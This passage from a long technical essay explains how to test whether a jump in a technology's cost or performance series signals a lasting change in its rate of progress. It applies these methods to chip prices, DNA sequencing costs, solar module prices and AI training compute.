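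Perron and Tomoyoshi Yabu developed a test in 2009 whose false-alarm rate is nearly the same whether the shocks are permanent or temporary, so the analyst need not settle that question first. As Casini and Perron explain, the test first removes the trend and estimates what fraction of last year's deviation survives into this year. This fraction is 1 for a random walk and 0 for independent errors around a line. If the estimate is within 1/√T of 1, where T is the number of observations, the method sets it to exactly 1. With 25 observations, this applies to any estimate above 0.8. The test then subtracts that fraction of last year's value from this year's value and looks for a break in what remains. When the fraction is 1, this means testing the yearly changes for a break.

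### When the jump is in the last year or two

All the searches described so far leave out the ends of the record, usually the first and last 15%. In a twenty-year record, that excludes any break in the last three years, even though recent jumps are the ones people want to know about.

Searching for a break closer to the end of a series produces more false alarms. Van Norden simulated a US productivity series of 652 months with no break in it. When he excluded 15% of the months at each end from the search, a test that should have raised false alarms 5% of the time raised them 6% of the time. When he excluded only 5%, or about 33 months, the rate was 8.6%. The number of months excluded matters more than the percentage. With a series of 120 months, excluding as much as 20% at each end, or 24 months, still gave a rate of about 9%.

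Andrews published a different test for this case, also in 2003. It asks whether the latest m years fit the old pattern worse than earlier stretches of the same length did. For a series of yearly changes, the calculation is short:

1. Add up the last m shocks, square the sum and divide by m.
2. Do the same for every earlier stretch of m consecutive years.
3. Find the share of earlier stretches that score at least as high. That share is the p-value, the chance of such a score if nothing has changed.

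The test compares the record only with its own past, so the shocks don't need to follow a bell curve, but the past must be long enough. In the ten-year record, no earlier shock is as large as the one in year ten, so the p-value is zero. Yet even if nothing has changed, there is a one in ten chance that the largest shock falls in the last year. Reducing that chance to one in twenty requires at least nineteen years of data before the jump, and many technology series cover fewer than nineteen years in total.

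The test is also sensitive to a rise in volatility, which makes the latest shocks large even when their average is zero. A rejection therefore can't distinguish a change in drift from a change in volatility. Van Norden had the opposite problem with Canadian data, whose volatility had fallen by half in the late 1980s. The older, noisier years made a recent change in drift hard to detect, so he rescaled the data before testing.

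He applied the test to each version of the output-per-worker series that Statistics Canada published, quarter by quarter, from 1990 to 2009. Most of the apparent breaks came up in recessions, and they tended to disappear abruptly as new figures arrived. Strong evidence of a change in early 1999 lasted until May 2002, when a revision of GDP erased it. In other cases, mainly in the 1990s, revisions created strong evidence where there had been none. The instability came partly from these revisions and partly from having more years of data after the supposed break.

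### One odd year or a short regime?

A method that allows regimes of any length can give an outlier a regime of its own. One such method minimizes the sum of the squared shocks, in units of K², plus a penalty of 2 ln n for each change-point, a common choice when K is known. Isolating one odd year takes two change-points, one on each side, which add 10.8 to the total in a fifteen-year record. It also removes the square of that year's shock, so any shock above about 3.3 K gets its own regime. The jump of 0.60, at 2.9 K, falls just short.

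Fearnhead and Rigaill (2016), in *Changepoint Detection in the Presence of Outliers*, solve this by capping how much any one observation can count. If the cap is two K, an odd year adds at most 4 to the total, which can never justify the penalty of 10.8 for two change-points. A lasting change in drift of 0.25, or 1.8 K, adds about 3.3 every year and needs only one change-point, so its total exceeds the penalty of 5.4 within a few years. They prove that only a cap of this kind protects against arbitrarily extreme outliers, and that reducing the weight of large shocks is not enough.

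Outlier models also help classify the jump. Chung Chen and Lon-Mu Liu set out the usual procedure in 1993, and Nathan Balke and Thomas Fomby used similar models to look for large shocks in postwar US economic data. For each date, the procedure estimates the size of several kinds of event, such as a recording error that reverses a year later or a lasting level shift, and divides each estimate by its standard error. If the largest ratio exceeds a threshold, often about three, the procedure removes that event, estimates the volatility again and repeats the scan. Removing events one at a time can reveal smaller outliers that larger ones had hidden. Finally, the procedure estimates all the events together.

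The same arithmetic also applies to a drift break, which raises every later change. The table gives the scores for year ten, using the drift and volatility from the first nine years. The last row shows a fourth continuation, in which a change of −0.20 in year eleven undoes the jump.

| Continuation | Recording error | Level shift | Drift break |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off record | 2.1 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
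| Fast record | 1.5 | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| Jump reversed in year eleven | 4.1 | 2.9 | 0.0 |

The level-shift score is the same in every row because, in a random walk, it uses only the change in year ten. *Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise* (2020) proves a similar result for noise that contains a random walk: as observations become more frequent, all the information about a sudden step comes from the difference between the two points on either side of it. Data from later years can show that the jump reversed or that the drift rose, but not whether a permanent step had an outside cause.

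### How many years does it take?

The number of years needed follows from a short calculation. Suppose the volatility K and the date of the possible break are known, with n₁ yearly changes before it and n₂ after. If the shocks are independent, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

K√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

A test at the 5% level calls the difference significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of passing that mark, the true change in drift, Δ, has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above it, or 2.8 in all. Setting Δ equal to 2.8 standard errors and rearranging gives

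1/n₁ + 1/n₂ = (Δ/2.8K)²

The next table applies this to a doubling of the drift, so Δ equals the old drift. The drift and volatility estimates come from Farmer and Lafond, except those for wind turbines and aluminium, which come from Lafond and colleagues.

| Technology | Δ | K | Years needed on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 | 4 |
| Hard disks | 0.58 | 0.32 | 5 |
| DNA sequencing | 0.84 | 0.83 | 15 |
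| Wind turbines | 0.038 | 0.047 | 24 |
| Solar modules | 0.10 | 0.15 | 35 |
| Primary aluminium | 0.022 | 0.080 | 207 |

If the price of solar modules began to fall twice as fast, a test would need about 38 new yearly changes, in addition to the 33 in Farmer and Lafond's data, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With an unlimited past record, it would still need 18. For hard disks, a doubling in the rate of progress would be detectable within a few years. The number of years needed grows with the square of K/Δ, the ratio of the volatility to the change in drift, so a 50% speed-up takes four times as long to detect as a doubling.

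These figures are optimistic. If the break date is estimated from the data, the threshold of 8.68 means that the change must exceed 2.95 standard errors instead of 1.96. This nearly doubles the years needed, to about 65 on each side of the break for solar and nine for hard disks. Carry-over between shocks also makes averages less reliable than their yearly spread suggests, which raises the years needed by about half if θ is 0.25 and by 90% if θ is 0.63.

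A change in drift was easier to detect in Van Norden's simulations for Canadian productivity. If growth doubled from 1.4% to 2.8% a year, the end-of-sample test had an even chance of detecting it after six quarters and about a 90% chance after five years. If growth rose by half, the chance after five years was about 40%. The doubling was fairly easy to detect because Canadian productivity had become so steady. Its drift was 1.4% a year and its volatility was a little under 1% a year, if the quarters were independent. That ratio is about as favourable as the one for hard disks.

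Van Norden's data were quarterly, but measuring more often does little to reveal a change in drift. The average change over a period is the last log value minus the first, divided by the number of years. Readings in between cancel out, so twelve monthly prices give no better estimate of a year's drift than the two at its ends. More frequent readings do help detect a change in volatility, because each one adds a shock to the estimate of K. With yearly data and bell-curve shocks, having the same 80% chance of detecting a doubling of volatility takes about 17 years of data on each side, for any technology. Monthly data could shorten that to a couple of years if errors in the monthly figures are small compared with the real movements.

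## What does each reading predict for the following years?

Testing for a doubled drift in solar prices would take decades of new data, and forecasters cannot wait that long. Each of the five readings of a jump implies its own forecast. In the solar example, the log price had been falling by 0.10 a year with a volatility of 0.15, and then it fell by 0.55 in one year. If the recorded price after that fall is set to 1, the price a year earlier was 1.73. The table gives the median later price under each reading and the range that should contain 80% of outcomes.

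| Reading | Yearly log change | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error that reverses | −0.10 | 1.42 (1.17–1.72) | 0.95 (0.62–1.46) | 0.58 (0.31–1.06) |
| Tail draw | −0.10 | 0.90 (0.75–1.10) | 0.61 (0.39–0.93) | 0.37 (0.20–0.68) |
| One-off jump | −0.10 | 0.90 (0.75–1.10) | 0.61 (0.39–0.93) | 0.37 (0.20–0.68) |
| Drift break (drift doubles) | −0.20 | 0.82 (0.68–0.99) | 0.37 (0.24–0.57) | 0.14 (0.07–0.25) |
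| Volatility break (K triples) | −0.10 | 0.90 (0.51–1.61) | 0.61 (0.17–2.20) | 0.37 (0.06–2.28) |

The ranges include only the uncertainty from future shocks, and are calculated as if the shocks were independent and the drift and volatility were known exactly. Realistic ranges are wider, especially after a drift break, when there are only a few years of data for estimating the new drift. With three years of data after the break, the five-year range runs from about half to twice the median.

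A price of 0.85 after one year would fit every row except the first. After five years, the median is 0.61 if the drift is unchanged and 0.37 if it has doubled, but the ranges still overlap. If the drift has not changed, there is a 7% chance that the price will be 0.37 or lower.

The jump added 0.45 of progress beyond the drift, or 4.5 years' worth at the old rate. If the old drift resumes, solar stays 4.5 years ahead of its former schedule. If the drift doubles, the lead grows by one year each year, to 9.5 years by the end of the fifth year. The extra drift would take 4.5 years to add as much progress as the jump did.

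A volatility break changes the average price but not the median. Farmer and Lafond forecast medians, partly because the average depends on the size of the noise. With K at 0.45, a few very high prices keep the average at about 1 for all ten years, while the median falls to 0.37.

The tail draw and the one-off jump have identical rows because the table uses the old drift and volatility for both. Their forecasts differ slightly once the forecaster re-estimates these parameters. A tail draw belongs in the data, and including it changes the drift to −0.113 and K to 0.167, which lowers the five-year median from 0.61 to 0.57.

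### How a short window creates a break

Suppose a five-year window contains the jump and four ordinary years with falls of 0.10. The estimated drift is then

−(4 × 0.10 + 0.55)/5 = −0.19

Projecting this estimate forward gives a price of 0.39 after five years, almost the same as the forecast for a doubled drift, although the drift has not changed. The estimate stays at −0.19 while the jump is in the window and returns to −0.10 when it drops out. One unusual year would thus make a chart of five-year averages show a sudden acceleration, a few fast years and a slowdown.

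Starting a new window in the year of the jump is worse. The estimated drift of the supposed new regime is −0.25 after two ordinary years following the jump, and still −0.145 after nine. If the drift really did change, the jump year belongs to the new regime, but it exaggerates the new rate because the forecaster noticed it for its large change. It is safer to estimate the new drift only from the years after the jump.

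Estimates of volatility have the same problem. *A comparison of two methods for detecting abrupt changes in the variance* (2016) describes simulated series whose variance changed sixfold, with one outlier soon after the change. The test based on running totals of squared shocks found a single change in 94% of the series, but it usually put the change at the outlier.

### Which years to keep

Even if the drift has changed, discarding the old data can make forecasts worse, as Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) showed in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*. Including old years biases the estimate toward the old drift but also makes it less noisy. When there are only a few new years, the reduction in noise can matter more than the bias.

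For a random walk whose drift changes once, Pesaran and Pick (2010), in *Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows*, give the exact trade-off. Let λ be the change in drift divided by K, and let the window contain n₁ old years and n₂ new ones. The expected squared error of a forecast one year ahead, in units of K², is

1 + λ²(n₁/(n₁ + n₂))² + 1/(n₁ + n₂)

The 1 is next year's shock, which no choice of window can remove. The middle term is the bias from the old years, and the last term is the noise in the estimated drift. Using only the new years removes the bias and leaves 1 + 1/n₂.

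The next table applies this to solar modules, using the 33 years before the jump and excluding the jump year itself. A doubled drift means λ = 0.67. The last column gives the probability of a doubling at which the two windows have the same expected error.

| Years since the jump | New years only | All years, drift unchanged | All years, drift doubled | Probability at which they tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
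| 1 | 2.00 | 1.03 | 1.45 | none |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.03 | 1.42 | none |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.03 | 1.40 | 82% |
| 5 | 1.20 | 1.03 | 1.36 | 52% |
| 10 | 1.10 | 1.02 | 1.29 | 29% |

For the first two years, the full record gives the better forecast even if the forecaster knows that the drift has doubled. After three years, the new data alone are slightly better if the drift has doubled and much worse if it hasn't, so a forecaster should be over 80% sure that it has doubled before discarding the old record. After ten years, being 30% sure is enough. The same thresholds apply to forecasts further ahead, because the drift error grows equally for both sets of data.

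Setting the two errors equal shows that dropping the old years improves the forecast only if the true change in drift exceeds K√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), one standard error of the difference between the two averages. Boot and Pick (2019), in *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, turned this condition into a test of whether the change is large enough that ignoring it would make forecasts worse, whereas the usual test is for any change at all. For a break at a known date, the 5% threshold rises from 3.84 to 7.00, so the estimated change must be 2.6 standard errors rather than 2. In a large collection of US economic series, they found that breaks big enough to matter for forecasting were two to three times rarer than the usual test indicates.

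A forecaster can also keep only some of the old data. Two years after a doubling, the best window for solar would include three of the old years, with an error of 1.36, compared with 1.42 for the full record and 1.50 for the new years only. Pesaran and Timmermann find that, in general, forecasters should keep more old data when the change in drift is small, when few new years are available, or when volatility has risen. If volatility rises but the drift stays the same, the forecaster should estimate the drift from the whole record and the width of the forecast range from the new years only.

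All of this assumes that the date of the break is known. Estimating an unknown date adds another source of error. In one of Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations, a small break came after observation 25, but the average estimated date was observation 16. Methods that combined forecasts from many windows without dating the break did best in that case, but dating the break first worked better when the break was large.

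Pesaran and Pick found a similar dividing line when they simulated random walks with 100 observations. When the drift changed by 0.75 K or less, averaging over windows forecast better than estimating the date of the change, but it did worse when the drift changed by a full K. Doubling solar's drift is a change of 0.67 K, which is within the range where averaging did better. For weekly returns on 20 stock-index futures, averaging reduced the typical forecast error by only about 3%, since most of the error came from new shocks. In *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2011) instead give each past observation its own weight. None of these methods is a safe default. Bauwens, Koop and colleagues (2011) compared forecasting models on 60 economic series and found that none was consistently best when there were breaks.

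### Two good years without a break

If shocks carry over from one year to the next, a tail draw also predicts a fast year after the jump. With θ = 0.63, a fresh shock of 0.45 adds 0.63 × 0.45, or about 0.28, to the next year's progress. The expected fall in log price that year is then 0.38, compared with 0.10 under the old drift and 0.20 under a doubled drift. The year after that, the expected fall returns to 0.10. The extra fall is permanent, so the median price after five years is 0.46, about halfway between the table's figures for an unchanged and a doubled drift.

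The 0.28 figure assumes that the whole 0.45 was a new shock, but some of it may have carried over from the year before. If the forecaster knows only the size of the jump, the expected follow-on is about 0.20.

The prediction also depends on the choice of θ. A value of 0.63 fits forecast errors up to 20 years ahead, but Farmer and Lafond found that the best forecasts would have come from 0.26 for one year ahead, 0.40 for two and 0.66 for ten. The follow-on effect concerns the next year, so 0.26 seems more suitable, and it implies only 0.12 of extra progress. The estimate from solar's own short record is lower still, at 0.05.

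Structural breaks could have inflated the value of 0.63 in two ways. When the drift changes, the years on each side tend to miss the overall average in the same direction, which looks like correlation between shocks. Breaks also make long-range forecasts miss by more. For a forecast 20 years ahead from a five-year window, independent shocks give an expected squared error of 100 K². If the drift typically differed by half a K between the window and the later years, that would add 20² × 0.5² K², or another 100 K², doubling the squared error without any carry-over. Changes in drift might also make the best-fitting θ rise with the horizon.

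Averaging is a simpler explanation for the smaller value. Many of the records give the average cost over each year, and Farmer and Lafond note that averaging can make the changes in a random walk appear correlated, as Holbrook Working showed in 1960. If a price follows a random walk throughout the year, the changes in its yearly averages have a correlation of about one quarter. This corresponds to a θ of 0.27, almost exactly the average Farmer and Lafond found across technologies.

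Breaks probably don't explain all the remaining correlation, since longer windows did reduce the forecast errors. A reasonable compromise is to use about 0.25 for the year after a jump and 0.63 for the width of long-range forecasts, where it doesn't matter whether the extra error comes from carry-over or breaks. Using 0.63 to attribute a run of good years to carry-over would be a mistake, because some of the runs that produced that value may have been breaks.

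At horizons beyond 11 years, technologies tended to improve slightly more slowly than forecast. Fewer technologies have records long enough to test this, but the result does not support a general expectation that progress speeds up.

### Updating the odds year by year

A forecaster can also assign a probability to each reading and revise it as data arrive. If the only possible break is in the year of the jump, the calculation is simpler than in a regime-switching model.

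Suppose that before the jump there was a 2% chance of a drift break that year, or about one break per 50 years of data. Suppose also that such a break adds one K to the yearly progress, so solar's drift goes from −0.10 to −0.25. This is somewhat more than a doubling. The jump was a shock of three K under the old drift but only two K under the new one. For bell-curve shocks, the ratio of the two likelihoods is

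e^(−2²/2) / e^(−3²/2) = e^2.5 ≈ 12

The prior odds of a break were 1 to 49, or a probability of 2%. Multiplying the odds by 12 gives about 1 to 4, or a probability of 20%. A break is therefore still unlikely even after a three-K jump, because breaks were rare to begin with. A prior probability of 0.5% would give 6%, and one of 10% would give 57%.

Each later year's shock z, measured in units of K from the old drift, multiplies the odds of a structural break by e^(z − 0.5). If next year's shock is +1, which matches the new drift, the probability of a break rises from 20% to 29%, and if it is zero, the probability falls to 13%. Either result changes the odds much less than the jump did.

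The result also depends on the assumed size of the break. If the drift changed by three K, the jump would be an average year and the likelihood ratio would be 90 instead of 12, which would raise the 2% prior to 65%. But such a break predicts another fall of 0.55 next year, and a shock of zero that year would bring the probability back to 2%. An explanation fitted to the jump will always account for it well, so it has to be tested against data from the following years.

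A tripling of volatility explains the jump better than the one-K drift break does, with a likelihood ratio of about 18. A shock of zero the next year would cut the odds of a volatility break by two thirds, because quiet years are less common when volatility is high. The next table shows the probabilities after the jump and after one more year, starting from priors of 2% for each kind of break and 96% for no lasting change.

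| Next year's shock | Log price change | No lasting change | Drift break | Volatility break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet known | – | 61% | 16% | 23% |
| −2 K | +0.20 | 57% | 1% | 42% |
| Zero | −0.10 | 78% | 12% | 10% |
| +1 K | −0.25 | 62% | 26% | 12% |
| +2 K | −0.40 | 35% | 39% | 26% |

The drift break starts at a probability of 16% here instead of 20% because the volatility break is now included as an alternative. A large shock in either direction makes a volatility break more likely, while a bad year almost rules out a drift break. A second very good year makes both more likely, but raises the probability of a drift break to only 39%.

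These figures assume independent shocks, and they can be badly wrong if part of one year's shock carries over into the next. With θ = 0.63, the expected shock in the year after the jump is 0.28, or 1.9 K, even under the old regime. A forecaster who compares only the drift break with no change and treats that shock as new evidence would raise the probability of a break from 20% to 50%. Allowing for carry-over removes nearly all of this increase, because a drift break would raise the expected extra progress in that year only from 0.28 to 0.34, a difference less than half the size of a typical new shock.

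The average log forecast, weighted by the readings' probabilities immediately after the jump, corresponds to a price of 0.54 after five years. This is a reasonable single forecast, but it doesn't show how much the readings disagree, and the range around it should be wide enough to include the outcomes possible under a volatility break.

### What to watch, and for how long

A measurement error that reverses should show up first. The next reading should be about 42% higher instead of 10% lower, a difference of three K. If the forecaster sets the cutoff halfway between these values, the chance of a mistake is about 7%. Later years add little because the reversal happens only once, so it is better to measure the jump-year price again by another method.

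Carry-over makes the first year after the jump a poor guide to the drift, so the second year is the first useful one. In a related result, Fearnhead and Rigaill prove that their capping method can never return a regime shorter than a minimum length. With a cap of two K and the common penalty of 2 ln n, that minimum is two years for a record of solar's length, which is far too few to measure a new drift.

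A drift break takes longest to confirm. In the one-K example, eight years at exactly the new drift raise the probability of a break from 20% to over 90%. Five years at exactly the old drift would cancel the evidence from the jump and bring the probability back to 2%. If the drift only doubles, the jump raises the probability from the prior of 2% to 11%, and reaching 90% takes about 20 years of average progress at the new rate. Real years will scatter around these averages, so the wait could be much shorter or longer.

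A tripling of volatility would normally be clear after two or three years, since shocks of 0.45 are easy to see in a series where shocks of 0.15 were typical. Price rises are especially useful evidence, because a faster drift makes them less likely and a higher volatility makes them more likely. A smaller rise in volatility would take much longer to establish.

A forecaster cannot use later prices to tell a tail draw from a one-off jump, and so has to find out what happened in the jump year. If a new factory process cut the cost once, for example, it helps to know whether that process can cut costs further and whether similar processes are coming.

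## What have past technologies shown?

For some technologies, the jump or bend happened long enough ago for later data to show whether it was an extreme draw or a structural break. The four below have published figures, so we can try the earlier calculations on them.

### Semiconductor prices

Economists track the price of computer chips at constant quality, so a faster chip sold at the old price counts as a price cut. The table gives the average yearly fall in price. The microprocessor data begin in 1988 and the other two series in 1975.

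| | Up to 1994 | 1994–2001 | 2001–2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microprocessors | 30% | 63% | about 40% |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | about 28% | about 48% | much slower again |
| All integrated circuits | 22.5% | about twice as fast | about 28% |

Economists ran a Bai–Perron search on the log changes in microprocessor prices and found breaks in the second quarter of 1994 and the last quarter of 2001, both significant at the 5% level. On a log scale, the drift went from −0.36 to −0.99 and then to −0.51. For memory chips, they found a break in late 1995 and weaker evidence of another in late 2001. For all chips together, they found only one break, in 1995, significant only at the 10% level. Memory prices swing with gluts and shortages, which makes a change in drift harder to detect.

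Price drift can change without a change in technology, because a price is a cost multiplied by a markup. In the late 1990s, the markup at Micron, the main US maker of memory chips, fell sharply, which explains most of the faster fall in memory prices. After 2001, markups recovered at both Micron and Intel, the dominant maker of microprocessors, so prices fell more slowly. Intel's production cost per transistor on its leading chips fell by about 35% a year from 1995 to 2005, with no slowdown in 2001.

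Engineers measure the technology more directly, by the time the industry takes to shrink the smallest feature on a chip by 30%, which halves the area of a component. *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) puts this cycle for Intel at 2.9 years from 1971 to 1994 and 1.9 years from 1994 to 2014. Miniaturisation sped up by about half, while the drift of microprocessor prices nearly tripled. Better chip designs may account for some of the difference. So the mid-1990s break in the technology was real, though smaller than the break in prices, and the 2001 break was mostly due to markups and product mix. The date of the mid-1990s break is uncertain, since the industry's technology roadmap first placed the shorter cycle in the mid-1990s and later moved it to 1998, about three years after the break in prices.

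The US Producer Price Index then showed a much bigger slowdown, with microprocessor prices falling by only 6% a year between 2009 and 2013. Byrne and colleagues think most of this slowdown was a measurement error. The index follows the price of each chip model over time. Suppose a chip costs $300 all year, and the next year a new chip that is 40% faster also costs $300. Neither model's price changes, so the index stays flat, although buyers now get 40% more speed for the same price.

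This did little harm while Intel cut the prices of old chips whenever it brought out better ones. Every desktop chip it introduced in 2000 and 2001 had a price cut within a year. For chips introduced between 2004 and 2009 the share was about 60%, and for later ones about 20%. Nobody outside Intel knows whether it stopped cutting prices or only stopped showing the cuts in its published list. Byrne and colleagues instead used a hedonic index, which estimates statistically how price depends on performance and uses that estimate to track the price of a given level of performance from year to year. By that index, prices fell by 42% a year from 2009 to 2013.

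How fast chip prices appear to have fallen depends on how one measures quality. An index based on technical specifications such as clock speed, which Flamm (2015) had also used, slowed sharply after 2004, much like the official one. Clock speeds had stopped rising because faster chips overheated, and Intel was getting more performance by putting several processors on one chip. A measure of what users get should count that gain, so I would trust the performance-based index more. A rough check also supports it. The list price of newly introduced chips fell by 11% a year from 2000 to 2013, and performance rose by 29% a year from 2004 to 2013, which implies that the price of a unit of performance fell by about 31% a year.

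Some of the slowdown was real, however. Performance on the same family of benchmarks had grown 60% a year in the 1990s and 41% a year from 2000 to 2004.

### DNA sequencing costs

The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has published how much its sequencing centres spend to read a million bases, or letters, of DNA. *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* (Wetterstrand and LoTempio) reprints the figures from September 2001 to May 2022. The averages below use one figure from each autumn and the last figure, from May 2022.

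| Period | Yearly log change | Yearly fall in cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–2007 | −0.43 | 35% |
| 2007–2008 | −4.65 | 99% |
| 2008–2011 | −1.26 | 72% |
| 2011–2014 | −0.10 | 10% |
| 2014–2015 | −1.53 | 78% |
| 2015–2022 | −0.13 | 12% |

The volatility of the first six yearly changes was 0.18, so the fall of 2007–2008 was a shock of about 23 K. That is too large to be a tail draw, even with any reasonable allowance for short records or heavy tails. It also has a well-known cause: in January 2008, the series switched from Sanger sequencing, the method behind the Human Genome Project, to machines that read vast numbers of short fragments at once.

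The size of the jump depends on the unit. The new machines read fragments of 75 to 150 bases, compared with 500 to 600 before, and shorter fragments are harder to piece together. NHGRI therefore assumes that most of the new machines must read each base 30 times on average to produce a usable human genome, compared with six times for the old method. In the year to October 2008, the cost per million bases fell by a factor of 104, but the cost per genome fell by a factor of 21, from $7.1 million to $343,000. At the old drift, the first drop would have taken eleven years and the second seven.

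The jump is so sudden partly because of how the costs were counted. The series covers production costs but not the cost of developing new technology. Wetterstrand and LoTempio explain that NHGRI often gathered data on new machines before the centres used them in production, but the cost curve did not include these machines until 2008. Several years of improvement in the new method could therefore have entered the curve within a few months.

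A forecaster who had looked into the cause could have expected something like this. In 2004, when sequencing a genome cost on the order of $10 million, NHGRI began funding new sequencing methods, aiming to cut the cost to $100,000 in five years. Its centres reported a cost of $108,000 in July 2009 and $70,000 that October.

It was much harder to tell how long the fast progress would last. Suppose a forecaster in October 2011 left out the jump year, as recommended earlier, and compared the three years after it with the six before. The drift had gone from −0.43 to −1.26, and the Chow test gives an F of 23. An F that large would occur in about two in a thousand tests if the drift had not changed. Sequencing a genome then cost $7,743. By October 2014, the cost would have fallen to about $175 at the new drift or $2,100 at the old one, but it actually fell only to $5,731.

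The test correctly detected that the drift had changed, but it could not show that the new drift would continue. The end of the burst could be detected fairly quickly. By October 2013, comparing the two slow years with the three fast ones before them gives a p-value of about 3%, but only for someone who had already picked 2011 as the date of the change.

The cost fell steeply again in 2015, from $4,211 per genome in April to $1,363 in July. The centres had begun to use the HiSeq X Ten, which had mostly the same chemistry as before but ran many instruments in parallel. This time, years of rapid decline did not follow. In 2010, halfway through the earlier burst, NHGRI had thought a genome might cost $1,000 or less within three to five years, but its centres did not get below that until 2019.

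From October 2011 to May 2022, the average drift was −0.25, slower than before 2008 even with the 2015 step included. The fall that began in 2008 was therefore a burst of about four years. Costs are still far below the old trend line, but on the per-genome measure the lead shrank from about twelve years of progress in 2011 to about seven in 2022. Anyone who looked only at the level of costs would still see rapid progress, although the technology had been improving more slowly than its old rate for a decade.

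The last readings are weak evidence of the current rate because the centres sequenced about 2 million megabases in each of the last two quarters, compared with more than 1.5 billion in the quarter to February 2020. Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* (2023) also ends in 2022, so it has no newer figure.

This history also affects the parameters used earlier for DNA sequencing, a drift of −0.84 and a volatility, K, of 0.83. They average the slow years with the burst, so they describe neither period. With that K, the jump in cost per genome looks like a shock of less than three K, but it was more than fourteen K by the standard of the preceding years.

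### Solar modules

Solar prices stalled in the 2000s, well above their long-run trend, and then fell sharply. The usual explanation is that a shortage of refined silicon kept prices high until new factories opened, many of them in China.

A forecaster during the stall could not have reliably told from prices alone whether solar had stopped improving. If five years with no net change follow 25 years with the usual drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15, the two averages differ by 1.4 standard errors, which is below the usual threshold for statistical significance. Even if the drift has not changed, any given five-year period has a 7% chance of ending with no net fall in price. A record of just over thirty years contains six separate five-year periods, so the chance of at least one such stall is about a third.

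This makes the stall look ordinary, but the argument is partly circular, because K was estimated from a record that includes the stall and the collapse. Farmer and Lafond attribute the wide range of their solar forecast to the large deviation from trend in the early 2000s. Like solar, acrylic fibre became about 10% cheaper each year, but its volatility was only 0.06. If solar's normal volatility had been that low, the chance of five years with no net fall would have been about 1 in 10,000.

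Forecasts provide a cleaner test. Nagy and colleagues (2013) forecast solar prices from data that ended in 2009, before much of the collapse. Farmer and Lafond used data up to 2013 and found their forecast consistent with the earlier one. The long-run forecast needed little change after either the stall or the four years that followed.

A random walk can produce a stall followed by a collapse only by coincidence, because a bad shock doesn't make a good one more likely. A shortage is a better explanation for this pattern. If it raised prices above their usual relation to costs, they would fall back when it ended, just as a measurement error reverses. Chip markups behaved this way after 1995. In both cases, part of the price movement was temporary and provided little evidence about the technology.

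The drift may also have changed earlier, around 1980. The price of a watt in 1956 was about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. Working backward from $0.82 in 2013 at 10% a year gives about $22 in 1980, so prices must have fallen by about 0.19 a year in logs before then, nearly twice the later rate. If volatility was 0.15 throughout, the difference is 2.1 standard errors. That is just significant for a date chosen in advance, but below the 2.95 required for a date chosen from the data. The result also depends on a single price from the 1950s.

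### Compute used to train AI models

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) collects estimates for 123 notable systems dating back to 1952 and fits straight lines to their logarithms.

| Systems | Number | Doubling time | Uncertainty range | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
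| All, 1952–2010 | 19 | 21 months | 17–29 months | 1.5× |
| Regular-scale, 2010–2022 | 72 | 6 months | 4–9 months | 4.3× |
| Large-scale, late 2015–2022 | 16 | 10 months | 8–17 months | 2.3× |

As explained earlier, fitting lines to log levels is a poor way to find breaks in a random walk. It is less risky here because each point is a separate project with its own budget, and a small model does not make the next one smaller.

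The bend around 2010 came without a jump. Moving the start of the new era from 2010 to 2012 hardly alters the estimated rates, so the change is clear even though its exact date isn't. It coincided with the rise of deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. Before then, compute had grown at about the pace of Moore's law, as one would expect if researchers kept spending similar amounts on better hardware. The later growth of more than fourfold a year also required larger budgets. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If compute grew about 4.5-fold a year, spending explains nearly 60% of the growth on a log scale.

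The third era is much less certain. It begins with AlphaGo, a Go-playing program that used far more compute than expected from the trend. Sevilla and colleagues decided by intuition which later systems belonged with it, and only afterward found a statistical threshold that justified the choice. They said they were not confident in the distinction and that the slower growth among large models might be noise. Among record-setting models alone, they found the same growth rate before and after September 2015.

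Earlier estimates show that a few data points can mislead. Amodei and Hernandez (2018) used 15 systems and found that compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is more than elevenfold growth a year. Three more years at that rate would have multiplied the largest training run by about 1,500. But Lyzhov (2021) pointed out that the largest model of 2020, GPT-3, had used only 1.5 times as much compute as the largest of 2017, and argued that growth had stalled. Sevilla and colleagues used many more systems and found that neither rate described the decade as a whole.

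Later data supported the bend of 2010 and counted against a lasting slowdown among large models. In a 2024 update, Epoch AI, a research organisation that continues this work, recommended a growth estimate of four to five times a year for both notable and frontier models. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) put growth since 2010 at 4.4 times a year, a doubling time of just under six months, and attributed most of it to higher spending. For frontier language models since 2020, Epoch AI estimates about fivefold growth a year, with a 90% range of four to six. Its analysis of what drives the growth also found similar slopes for the top 5, 10 and 15 models, so the result depends little on where one draws the line between large and ordinary models.

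The fitted trend for the large-scale group of models reached about 8 × 10²³ operations in early 2022. If it had continued to double every ten months, it would have reached about 1.4 × 10²⁵ by mid-2025. Grok 4, which xAI released that summer, used about 5 × 10²⁶, some 35 times as much.

### Which breaks lasted, and how soon anyone could tell

| Apparent break | What happened to it | How long it took to tell |
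|---|---|---|
| Faster miniaturisation of chips, mid-1990s | Lasted about 20 years | About 7 years until economists took notice |
| Faster fall in chip prices, 1994–1995 | Ended in 2001 | Clear by 2004, with data on markups and costs |
| Near-halt in official microprocessor prices, after 2009 | Mostly a measurement error | Several years |
| Faster fall in sequencing costs, 2008 | Ended around 2011 | Two slow years |
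| Stall in solar prices, 2000s | Reversed | A few years, once prices collapsed |
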